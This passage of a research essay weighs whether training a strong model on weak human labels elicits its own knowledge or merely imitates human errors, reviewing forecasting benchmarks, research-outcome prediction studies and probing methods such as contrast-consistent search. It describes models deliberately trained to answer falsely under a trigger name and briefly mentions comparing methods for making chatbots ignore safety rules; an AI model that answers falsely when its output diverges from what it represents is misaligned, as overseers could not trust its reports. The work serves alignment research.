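*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the latest gap, meaning that two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time. This does not prove that the teams are equal. For the spring season, Metaculus gives a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37, which includes a modest lead for either side. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer, ahead of every individual bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in August 2026 in the Metaculus Cup, which both people and bots enter. De Neufville is a forecaster who works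 with one of the AI companies in the field.

Parity makes the weak-to-strong test harder to run, because if the ceiling is no better than the human supervisors, there is no gap to recover and the PGR is meaningless. Researchers could create a gap by using the general public's forecasts as labels. But a student that improved from the public's level to superforecasters' level might only be simulating a better human forecaster. The student would have to beat the best human forecast available, which is often the market price, to separate the two readings.

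### Copying the market

ForecastBench shows its forecasters the price of each market question from ten days before their forecasts are due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated what a forecaster would score by submitting that price as the forecast. On an index where always saying 50% earns 50 points and perfect forecasts earn 100, copying the price earns 70.9. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Most of their apparent skill on these questions came from the price, and they would have scored higher by copying it.

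Dominus also compared 527 forecasters with the market. 442 did significantly worse, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median were both ahead. The comparison is somewhat harsh because it uses the market price on the day the forecasts were due, which was more accurate than the older price the forecasters saw (Brier scores of 0.077 and 0.084). A few systems may therefore have beaten the older price without showing up in this analysis. Even against the older price, though, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better than a copier.

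Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also raises the problem that a model may copy market prices. The firm, which sells human forecasts, cites a correlation of 0.994 between the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, and the market prices the model had seen. Dominus rightly adds that this resemblance does not prove copying, since a model and a market may respond to the same news. But forecasts this close to the market prices can add little information to them.

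Models also tend to do worse than the market when they cannot see its price. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models dated news about past events and hid the market's probabilities. All 12 did worse than the market. The best model scored 0.546 and the market 0.498, where lower is better. These figures use a version of the Brier score that also covers questions with several possible answers and gives higher numbers than the usual version.

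*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports the clearest exception. On market questions from ForecastBench, the system scored 0.075 with access to the market price, while the price alone scored 0.096 (lower is better). This suggests that a model can add information that the market price lacks. But other models had already answered these questions in 2024, so this was probably a retrospective test, in which leaked information is harder to rule out.

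The best questions for detecting a forecasting advantage are those on which the market is uncertain. About half of the market questions on ForecastBench have a price within five points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little room for improvement. Dominus found that forecasters did best relative to the market when the market was least certain. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) shows a similar pattern in an open model that learned from about 2,100 questions. The model finished only slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 overall, and its advantage was concentrated in 104 questions that the market had priced between 30% and 70%. A weak-to-strong test should focus on such questions, but would need far more than 104.

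Current evidence suggests that models rarely contain much information that a busy market has missed. A student's failure to beat the market would therefore mean little unless the outcome-trained copy had beaten the market by a clear margin.

### Leaks from the future

Waiting for events takes months, so researchers often run backtests instead. They take questions that have already resolved and try to restrict the model to what people knew at an earlier date. A leak of later information would favor the optimistic reading. The human forecasters did not have that information, so a student that used it would appear to know something that no person knew.

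Some leaks follow from how researchers choose the questions. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a researcher can score the question in 2025, the answer must be "no", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% in another were trivial for the same reason. Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports can be worse. One asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand.

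Search engines are another source of leaks. They misdate pages, and publishers update articles without changing the date. Even correctly dated results can reveal later events, because search engines rank old pages using newer data. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

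A model's stated training cut-off is also unreliable. GPT-4o reported a cut-off of October 2023 and no knowledge of later events. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cut-off was November 2023, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on November 15, 2023. They concede that this might have been a guess, since press reports in October had discussed a possible meeting.

Ye and colleagues reduce these risks by building their own archive of 18.8 million news articles. They filter articles by date before ranking them, and leave a two-day gap between the last forecast and the close of each market. These precautions are sensible but still depend on accurate dates and on the model's training data. Forecasts of events that have not yet happened are much safer for a result that is supposed to show knowledge no human had.

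Asking about future events prevents answers from leaking to a model, but the model may still have access to human forecasts. People on Manifold, another prediction market, had been betting since May 2023 on whether AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model may have read such predictions during training or may find them through a search. It could then match human forecasters by repeating their predictions, even if the researchers never show it a market price.

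### Questions people know how to ask

Forecasting questions always ask about things people understand. People write them, the evidence is mostly news people can read, and the answer is usually yes or no. A model could beat every human forecaster by reading more and weighing familiar evidence better. Such a result would count against the strong form of the pessimistic reading, but much less against the mild form. To test the mild form, researchers could compare forecasts on well-documented subjects, such as national elections, with forecasts on subjects that have few precedents. Forecasts of scientific results may take a model somewhat further from what people know.

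Subjects on which forecasters share a bias would be especially useful. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI then solved one. One event that was given a 5% chance proves little. But if people keep making the same mistake, and a student trained on their forecasts avoids it, averaging out their errors cannot be the explanation. The AI forecasters' similar error is a bad sign for optimists, although the models may have lacked the knowledge to make better forecasts.

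This method fails most clearly on questions about causes. No one can score a forecast that one party's victory would be worse for the economy than the other's, because only one party wins. Alexander reports that researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are studying such forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved game, change one decision and observe the difference. This gives them correct answers to causal questions, but only within a game whose rules people wrote.

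## Predicting the results of research before it is done

A model cannot have read the results of an experiment that nobody has run or published. The same is true of future world events, but experiments leave less to chance, and their results are facts about how something works. Researchers also tend to have firm views about what will work in their own field. If a model learned from those views and still predicted the results that surprised the experts, imitation would be a poor explanation of its success.

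### Why experiments make a sharper test

Researchers can repeat an experiment to find out how much of its result was luck, which is impossible with an election. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 machine-learning experiments and repeated 24 of the experiments nine times each with different random seeds. They measured errors relative to the usual change in score from one experiment to the next. Predicting no change gave an error of 0.608, and chance alone accounted for an error of at least 0.211. The models' error was about halfway between the two.

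The outcome also depends little on who implements the idea. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had two AI models implement the same 66 ideas for changing a machine-learning system. The results were nearly the same for 58 of the ideas.

A test of the two readings needs experts who err in the same direction, which they sometimes do. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analyzed 53,298 forecasts of research findings, including forecasts for 66 projects with known results. The average forecast was quite informative, but forecasters tended to overestimate treatment effects, a bias that averaging more forecasts would not remove.

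Social science experiments have a drawback as a test because they are about people, so a model that was good only at imitating people should do well at predicting their results. Experiments on chemicals or computer programs don't have this problem. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. Its predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, which was at least as good as human forecasters managed.

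### Which of two ideas works better

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked models which of two AI research ideas would perform better. A question might describe two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules and name three benchmarks. The right answer is the method that wins on more of them. The researchers took each pair from a single conference paper so that the conditions matched, and dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks.

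This gave 6,000 older pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. The main model in the study, GPT-4.1, has a training cut-off of June 1, 2024, and every test pair includes at least one idea published after that date. Sixteen students checked the test pairs against the original papers, and the rate of wrong labels fell from 11% to 2.5% over four rounds of cross-checking. The finished system combined a copy of GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on the outcomes of the training pairs, with an agent that searched for papers from before the cut-off.

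For comparison, 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP) judged 45 of the test pairs, with five assigned to each of five topics. They spent an average of nine minutes on each pair, and about two-thirds had published on their topic.

| Forecaster | Pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with paper search, before training | Full test set | 51.9% |
| Trained system | Full test set | 77.0% |
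| Majority of five experts | 45 NLP pairs | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 45 NLP pairs | 60.0% |
| Trained system | 45 NLP pairs | 64.4% |
| Trained system | 33 pairs with unpublished ideas | 63.6% |

The other untrained models, including OpenAI's o3, also scored close to 50%, even with the same paper search.

The system's lead over the experts is promising, but it is a lead of 29 correct answers to 22. If the two scores were independent, that difference would be only about one and a half standard errors. The figure for the best expert on each topic overstates human accuracy, because Wen and colleagues chose the best performers using the same 45 pairs.

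The experts also often disagreed with one another. Individual experts agreed with the majority on 75.1% of their judgments, which Wen and colleagues compare to the agreement among conference reviewers. But five people answering by coin toss would agree with their own majority 69% of the time. Many of the 23 pairs that the majority got wrong may therefore have been close votes that went the wrong way by chance.

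Leakage is a risk in any retrospective test, so Wen and colleagues also used ideas that had never appeared online. These came from an earlier study in which an AI agent and human experts proposed new ways of prompting language models, and other researchers spent about 100 hours implementing each one. The system picked the winner in 21 of 33 pairs, each of which compared a new idea with an existing baseline. Someone guessing at random would do at least that well about 8% of the time. If most of the new ideas failed, always picking the baseline would also have worked well.

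Part of the system's accuracy may come from superficial features. Wen and colleagues had a language model propose features that might distinguish the ideas the system preferred from those it rejected, such as being more mathematical, and kept 289 of them. Accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where the winning idea had the feature and 68.5% on the rest. This bias is moderate, and some of it may be justified, since more specialized methods often do work better.

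### What training on outcomes added

The scoring exaggerates the rise from 52% to 77%, which looks like training bringing out a hidden ability. Models saw each pair twice, with the ideas in both orders, and got credit only if they picked the right idea both times. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, and one that always preferred the first idea would score zero. If, for example, the untrained GPT-4.1 had picked the same idea in both orders for 70% of the pairs, its score of 52% would mean it was right on 74% of those. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from learning to ignore the order.

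Even so, the training probably drew on something GPT-4.1 already had. Training on the same 6,000 pairs raised the score of GPT-3.5, an older model, only from 45.0% to 53.7%. If the pairs had taught a simple rule, GPT-3.5 should have been able to learn it too. Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 benefited from stronger reasoning and more recent knowledge of AI research. But a stronger model may also learn new things faster, so this does not prove that GPT-4.1 had the ability before training.

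Both readings can explain the result. Optimists can say that the model had learned patterns from thousands of papers and needed only a signal to use them, which experts' guesses might also have supplied. Pessimists can say that the untrained model did about as well as human experts because it answered much as they would. On this view, it improved because training on the outcomes penalized it wherever human intuition was wrong, and training on experts' guesses would have rewarded the same mistakes. The study cannot show which explanation is right because its labels were correct.

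A larger study has the same limitation. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public NLP leaderboards. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 20% to 25% before training and 77.1% after training on outcomes. GPT-5 scored 61.1% without this training. The test ideas came from the same years as the training ideas, so this first result is only weak evidence of how well the model would predict later research.

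On 705 pairs from outside NLP, reported in 2024 or later, the best trained version of Qwen3 scored 49% and GPT-5 scored 46%. These scores are well above the 25% expected from independent guesses, but a model that guessed once per pair and kept the same answer would score 50%. Results were more encouraging on the test set that Wen and colleagues had built, where one version of Qwen3 reached 67.5% without further training. But this version's explanations often became superficial, for example that an idea was better because it was more recent, when the descriptions contained no dates.

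Untrained models can now do better than chance, at least on an easier task. Bansal and colleagues gave five models a working machine-learning program, its score and a proposed change to the code. Without training on outcomes from this dataset, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of 269 changes. The weakest model, Kimi K3, was right for 69%. Opus 5.5's predictions explained about half the variance in the results, though it underestimated the large changes.

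The study has no human forecasts, and half of the changes were attempts to make the score worse, and those may be easier to recognize than the better of two serious methods. It still weakens the pessimistic account of the 2025 result, because current models can state useful predictions about experiments without first learning from thousands of similar outcomes. However, their developers may have trained them on other machine-learning tasks with scored results.

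### Plausible directions and actual results

An older benchmark, BrainBench, uses the probabilities a model assigns to text instead of its answers to questions. For *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) took 200 abstracts from a neuroscience journal and altered the findings in each, for example by turning an increase into a decrease. They counted a model as correct if the original text had lower perplexity than the altered one. The models averaged 81.4%, while 171 neuroscientists asked to pick the original averaged 63.4%.

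The models did not seem to be imitating the neuroscientists. How hard people found each item correlated at only 0.15 with how hard a model found it, compared with 0.75 between models. Models that had only been pretrained did better than their chat versions, and Luo and colleagues suspect that training for conversation interferes with scientific inference. Pessimists could take this as a sign that human feedback obscures what a model knows, but surprise may just be a poorer measure of a chat model's judgment.

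Later work makes BrainBench look less like a test of scientific insight. Wen and colleagues call it easy, because even a small fine-tuned model exceeds 80%. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed text also excelled at it, so success may require only learning the patterns in which words occur together in neuroscience papers. But some of those patterns must extend beyond the altered sentences, because the models Luo and colleagues tested did much worse when shown those sentences without the rest of the abstract.

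*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CUSP, a newer benchmark built from 4,760 scientific advances between January 2024 and March 2026. It tests separately whether a model can recognize a promising approach and whether it can predict that the approach will succeed. On advances after its training cut-off, GPT-5.4 picked the approach that had worked from four options 79.2% of the time. It was right 49.1% of the time about whether a particular advance would happen by a certain date, and always answering "no" would have scored 57%. When it had to propose its own approach, graders gave it 3.3 out of 10 for resemblance to the one that had worked.

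This pattern fits the mild form of the pessimistic reading. Published work may show which approaches are promising but not which will succeed. However, the yes-or-no score is weak evidence about foresight, because GPT-5.4 got only about 50% on advances from before its cut-off, hardly better than on later ones, even though it might have read about the earlier ones. Many questions described either a real finding or a slightly altered version of it, so they may partly test whether a model can spot a small change in a very specific claim.

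People correctly answered 73% of yes-or-no questions about a sample of 100 advances in AI, while GPT-4o, given the same background material, correctly answered 52.5%. The material therefore contained useful information that GPT-4o did not use. However, GPT-4o is an old model, and the participants answered after many of the advances had happened, though they were told to skip any they recognized.

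The CUSP results cannot show whether the models lacked the knowledge or failed to report it, because CUSP did not also test copies of them trained on outcomes. In the 2025 study of idea pairs, models without this training also seemed to lack the knowledge, but GPT-4.1 predicted results better after training on 6,000 outcomes.

### Training on experts' guesses

None of these studies trained a model on experts' guesses. Researchers could do so by running the three-way comparison described earlier on the existing idea pairs. The student and the imitator would train on experts' guesses about which idea will win, and the strong ceiling would train on the actual outcomes. Researchers would then compare all three on new pairs that most experts get wrong. At nine minutes per guess, labeling 6,000 training pairs would take experts about 900 hours. A few hundred labels might be enough if they only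 have to elicit what the model knows.

The experts' majority guesses on the 45 NLP pairs were no more accurate than chance. Labels that poor contain almost no information about which ideas succeed, so a student's failure to learn from them would prove little. The experts should label pairs they can judge reasonably well.

Experts may be able to tell which of their own predictions are likely to be right. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models on 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Experts were right about 20% of the time overall, but their accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. Models scored between 14% and 26%, and their accuracy barely varied with how predictable they judged an outcome to be. Researchers could therefore train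 a model on the predictions that experts trust and test it on the rest. They should first check in each field that experts' confidence tracks their accuracy, because DellaVigna and Vivalt found that more confident forecasters of social science results were less accurate.

As with market prices, plain fine-tuning would not be enough to distinguish the student from the imitator. The auxiliary confidence loss suits this task better than it suits forecasts of world events, because one idea usually wins, so a firm answer is appropriate. Leaderboards also allow a consistency check. If a model ranks idea A above B and B above C on the same benchmark, it should rank A above C.

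*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) suggests viewing weak-to-strong training in terms of complementary knowledge, which could explain how a student with 60% accuracy and a teacher with 70% might produce a model with 75%. The low correlation between human and model difficulty on BrainBench is a hopeful sign because it suggests that experts and models make different mistakes.

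A second panel of experts would have to confirm the errors here too. If the 23 errors on the NLP pairs were pure chance, a new panel would get about half of those pairs right.

On pairs that both panels get wrong, a model with no relevant knowledge that guesses consistently would be right half the time, while a human simulator would almost always be wrong. A student therefore has to score clearly above 50% to show that it has knowledge the experts lack. The following figures are invented and assume that the human simulator scores 10% and the strong ceiling 75%.

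| Student's accuracy where most experts are wrong | What it would favor |
|---|---|
| About 70% | The optimistic reading. The guesses brought out nearly all of the model's knowledge, including where they were wrong. |
| About 15% | The strong form of the pessimistic reading. The student gives the experts' answers although the model could do better. |
| About 70% for ideas close to published work, and much less for unusual ones | The mild form of the pessimistic reading. |
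| About 50% throughout | Neither reading clearly. The student has stopped copying the experts but does not pick the better idea. |

The first result would recover 92% of the gap between imitator and ceiling, and the second 8%. With 100 pairs, the standard error of the student's accuracy would be at most five percentage points, which is small enough to tell these results apart.

The test would fail if the ceiling were also near 50%. An easy first step in judging how likely that is would be to count, in existing data, the pairs that the trained system got right and the experts got wrong. On the 45 NLP pairs, the system was right 29 times and the majority of experts 22 times, so the count must be at least seven of the 23 pairs the experts got wrong. It would be about 15 if the system's successes were unrelated to the experts'.

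Laboratory experiments could supply questions on which experts share stronger convictions. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 13 combinations of models and settings rank the outcomes of unpublished experiments in 16 tasks, and 12 of them did significantly better than random. When they ranked battery electrolytes by how well they conduct ions, all 13 had rank correlations of at least 0.89 with the measured order. But when 12 of them ranked similar electrolytes by the range of voltages each electrolyte tolerates, the correlations ran from −0.55 to 0.07. On the benchmark's 100 published tasks, the models' rankings resembled each other (0.52) more than they resembled the measurements (0.33).

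Tu and colleagues attribute this to simple rules of thumb that the models share. These experiments would suit the test well if chemists use the same rules and make the same errors, and if a copy trained on outcomes could learn to do better. Asking a few chemists to rank the electrolytes would show whether the first condition holds.

To test the mild form of the pessimistic reading, researchers would also have to grade ideas by how far they are from published work. Jaffe and Sherburn offer a possible scale. They sorted 540 AI-generated solutions to research tasks into four groups, according to whether the solution tuned a known recipe, combined known parts, modified a part or invented a new one. None fell into the last group, so researchers would have to look elsewhere for ideas at that end of the scale, which would be the most informative.

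## Misconceptions and competing features in current models

Nobody has yet trained a model on experts' guesses about unfinished research, but researchers have tested current models on simpler cases in which the truth differs from someone's opinion. Some tests use popular misconceptions. In others, researchers add an opinion to the text and check whether elicitation finds the opinion or the truth.

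### Popular errors with published corrections

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA*, the benchmark on which ICM did so well. Some people answer these questions falsely because of a misconception. One asks what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and the popular but false answer is arthritis. They tested many of the questions on GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, and dropped those it consistently answered correctly.

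With a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, GPT-3 avoided false statements on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a medium-sized version of GPT-3 answered that it would shatter, while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck. Larger models did better when Lin and colleagues changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, so the structure of the questions probably didn't cause the worse performance. The larger models were better at predicting human text, including its mistakes.

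Pessimists would expect a model to repeat misconceptions if nobody has trained it to tell the truth. But Llama 3 often contained the correct answers too. With ICM, Wen and colleagues got it to judge about 91% of the candidate answers correctly, so the method did not simply elicit what a believer in the misconceptions would say.

It may still have elicited what a fact-checker would say. Lin and colleagues list a source for every question, often a Wikipedia page, and their human participant had internet access and a suggested two minutes per question. The corrections were easy to find, so Llama 3's training data probably included most of them. The data may also have included discussion of the benchmark, which *HalluLens* (2025) describes as one of the most highly cited tests of factual accuracy. A model could do well just by rejecting anything that sounds like a well-known myth.

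The TruthfulQA result therefore counts against a crude version of the pessimistic reading, in which elicitation produces the most common human answer. The result is consistent with the mild version, which predicts success wherever experts have corrected an error in print. ICM also used no human labels, so a direct test of weak supervision would need to train the model on labels from people who believe the misconceptions.

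### Searching for truth by its consistency

Before ICM, some researchers hoped that logical consistency would be enough to locate truth in a model's activations. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, and on the assumption that few other features in a language model follow the same rule.

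CCS turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". The model processes both, and the researchers record its activations. They subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that a probe cannot succeed merely by detecting the last word. A linear probe then assigns each text a probability of being true. Training adjusts the probe to minimize this loss, averaged over all the questions:

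$$L=\underbrace{\big[p^{+}-(1-p^{-})\big]^2}_{\text{consistency}}+\underbrace{\min\{p^{+},\,p^{-}\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

Here $p^{+}$ is the probability for the "Yes" text and $p^{-}$ the probability for the "No" text. The consistency term is zero when the two add up to 1. A probe could satisfy that term by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the confidence term penalizes the probe unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

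The loss stays the same if the probe swaps true and false throughout. Burns, Ye and colleagues resolved this by choosing whichever direction gave the higher accuracy, which requires correct answers but uses only one bit of information from them.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after a correction for their bias towards particular answers, and a probe trained on correct labels gave 83.7%. CCS also seemed to work when a model's answers got worse. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The researchers saw similar behavior when the added questions had correct answers, so this may not be a case of a probe finding the truth while the model imitates errors.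 The unusual prompt may have confused the model instead.

### A probe that finds someone's opinion

CCS can also find features unrelated to truth. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove that a probe can reach zero CCS loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, let $h$ be 1 for questions with an even number of words and 0 for the rest. A probe that sets $p^{+}=h$ and $p^{-}=1-h$ is always consistent and confident, so its loss is zero, even though it tracks only whether the word count is even.

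The proof shows that such probes can exist, but not that training will find them. Which probe training finds depends on what is most prominent in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with movie reviews that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, had to classify as positive or negative. They first added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. With these words added, CCS and two other unsupervised methods did no better than chance at classifying the reviews. The other two methods separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts instead, and CCS did the same in many of its runs.

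They then replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on movie reviews whose answers everyone copies, and included her view of the review, which was randomly set to positive or negative. All the unsupervised methods mostly recovered Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. A probe trained on correct labels still predicted the sentiment well, so the model had the relevant information.

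This is close to what pessimists fear, though the prompt made Alice's opinion unusually prominent. It ended with someone else giving an opinion, right after a statement that everyone copies Alice. Farquhar and colleagues also concede that the probe may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice, rather than representing Alice's belief.

Another experiment avoids that problem by leaving Alice's opinion unstated. The model had to identify the topic of a text, and the examples in the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, gave Alice's wrong answers about companies but were accurate on other topics. The other two unsupervised methods stayed accurate, so an implied opinion was a weaker distraction than a stated one.

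Adding more consistency checks, as Jan Leike proposes, might not solve the problem. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, because this helps to predict what they write, and those beliefs can be consistent too. Having so many alternatives undermines the optimists' argument that a model tracks only a few properties resembling truth. But their number may not matter much, because choosing among a thousand belief systems takes only about ten bits of information. The difficulty is finding questions that distinguish the truth from the belief system most similar to it.

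### Models that answer falsely for one character

A few correct labels may provide this information. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to answer truthfully when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". When checking addition, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They made 96 such models, using 12 datasets and eight base models.

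"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" trained probes on the activations of models that answered Alice's questions correctly but made systematic errors on Bob's. On Alice's questions, the correct answer was also what the model was about to say, so the probes could have learned to detect either. The paper then applied them to Bob's questions, where the two could differ, to test which they had learned.

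Probes on the middle layers usually gave the correct answer even when the model was about to give Bob's. The best type recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts. In a harder test, the researchers trained the probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. The best probes scored 0.79 (guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1). Probes trained to give Bob's answers scored 0.53, and probes trained and tested on Alice's scored 0.87, so the best probes recovered about 75% of the gap between the two. In layers closer to the output, probes sometimes gave Bob's answer.

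These results encourage optimists because a probe trained on labels for easy questions recovered correct answers to hard ones that the model was about to get wrong. The share recovered also tended to rise with the capability of the base model. But the training labels ruled out Bob's errors, because he makes them on easy questions too, and a probe that learned his rule would have done badly on Alice's examples. Human supervisors could not rule out their own errors this way, because their labels would contain the same errors.

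Unsupervised methods did less well. CCS recovered 54% of the gap when it trained only on Alice's easy questions, without their labels, but only 15% when it trained on all the questions, including Bob's. Unsupervised methods are attractive mainly because they can use questions nobody can label, but in this experiment adding such questions made the results much worse.

### Competing features in more realistic data

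Added words and invented characters imitate real data poorly. *Three Concrete Challenges*, by Callum Canavan, Aditya Shrivastava and colleagues, tests a wider range of methods on more realistic problems. Some methods prompt the model. Bootstrapped prompting, for instance, is similar to ICM but takes less compute. The model labels examples, then uses those labels in its next prompt to label more. Other methods train probes, either without labels or on an easy labeled task, in this case comparing the sizes of numbers.

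The tests with competing features used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The researchers added distractions to pairs of math solutions from GSM8K and used distractions that occur naturally in two other datasets.

| What the model had to judge | Competing feature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two math solutions is right | A professor agrees with one, chosen at random | Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points |
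| The same | One solution has extra punctuation | Most stayed within 5 points of their usual accuracy |
| The same | One solution is in the past or future tense | Most stayed within 2 points |
| Whether a political statement is factually correct (LIAR) | Whether the statement is left-wing | All but one type of method followed political leaning more than factual correctness |
| Whether an online comment is sexually explicit (Civil Comments) | Whether it is toxic | All but bootstrapped prompting followed toxicity about as much or more |

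The professor's opinion did far more damage than the changes in style, which fits the pessimists' concern that opinions are especially salient to language models. But a small model that is uncertain about the arithmetic has some reason to rely on a professor's opinion, so the damage may partly reflect a reasonable use of poor evidence.

The results on LIAR are more worrying for optimists. The explicit question in the prompt was whether the statement was factually correct, but most methods still sorted the statements by politics. Part of the reason may be that an 8-billion-parameter model can hardly contain the facts needed to check every claim by a politician. But in that case a good method should have produced uncertain or random answers instead of sorting by politics.

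Unbalanced training data also caused problems, though not in every case. CCS assumes that about half the answers are "yes", yet on GSM8K it did at least as well as usual when every solution in the training set was wrong. It did much worse when every solution was right. In the test with computer commands, unsupervised methods scored at most 0.75 on very unbalanced data, while a probe trained on comparing numbers scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama but only 0.67 with the smaller one. The unsupervised methods did poorly even on balanced data. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, attribute this partly to distractions such as the length of the text.

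The test that mixed math with political value judgments is the clearest example of a method settling on a viewpoint. Bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct, which means it found a coherent set of political views in the model and labeled them as fact. The political questions had no right answers, so the method did not select an opinion over a known truth.

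### Two partial remedies

Canavan and colleagues tried two ways to make the methods more reliable. One was to combine many probes, in the hope that some would track truth even if the most prominent one did not. They used 128 or 256 probes, which pointed either in random directions or along the directions in which the activations varied most. They then reversed any probe that disagreed with the rest on most examples.

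The other remedy was to train one probe on the CCS loss for unlabeled hard examples and on correct labels for easy ones. In a variant that used both remedies, they gave more weight to probes that did well on the easy examples. Unsupervised training should reveal which concepts are prominent in the hard data, and the easy labels should help choose between them.

Both remedies helped in some cases, but neither was reliable. Only ensembles of probes along the directions of greatest variation avoided following political leaning on LIAR, and they did not solve the similar problem on Civil Comments. The researchers also tried an earlier remedy from Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, which aims to remove distracting features by grouping similar activations before normalizing them. It did not appreciably help when the distraction was a professor's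 opinion.

Canavan and colleagues did not test any method that fine-tunes the model, including weak-to-strong training. They note that weak-to-strong methods use confidence losses similar to the unsupervised techniques they studied. The same problems could therefore arise with the auxiliary confidence loss, which strengthens whatever the student already predicts. But weak-to-strong training uses labels that carry information about the target, which unsupervised methods lack, so fine-tuning might do better.

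LIAR would allow a more direct test. Researchers could ask supporters of one party which of its statements are true, fine-tune a student on their answers, and check its accuracy on the statements that most of those supporters get wrong. Training a second copy of the student on the fact-checkers' verdicts would show how accurate the model can be on those statements.

### How closely planted opinions resemble human error

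These experiments show that current unsupervised methods tend to find the most prominent feature, which is sometimes an opinion. Pessimists are therefore right that a model can represent the correct answer while elicitation produces something else. But an opinion that researchers add to a prompt differs from a widespread human error in ways that affect both sides of the argument.

The experiments probably exaggerate the danger in one respect, because an added opinion is stated in the text. With a real question, the model has to supply the popular answer itself, from what it has learned about people, so that answer may be less prominent. Alice's opinion about companies is consistent with this, since it was unstated and misled only one of the three unsupervised methods.

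In another respect they understate it. Researchers choose the added opinions at random, so those opinions are right only half the time, whereas human opinion is usually right. Suppose the majority opinion is right on 90% of the questions in a benchmark. A method that finds the majority opinion will score 90% and look like a success, while one that finds Alice's opinion will score 50% and obviously fail. Human opinion is also harder to rule out with correct labels, because out of 20 such labels, about 10 would contradict Alice but only about 2 would contradict the majority.

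Optimists can reply that these methods are early and that better prompts would point the model to the right concept. There is some evidence that prompts help, since the unsupervised methods became more accurate when Farquhar and colleagues told Chinchilla to interpret TruthfulQA's questions literally. But the prompts for LIAR named the right concept and most methods still tracked politics instead, so clear instructions are not always enough.

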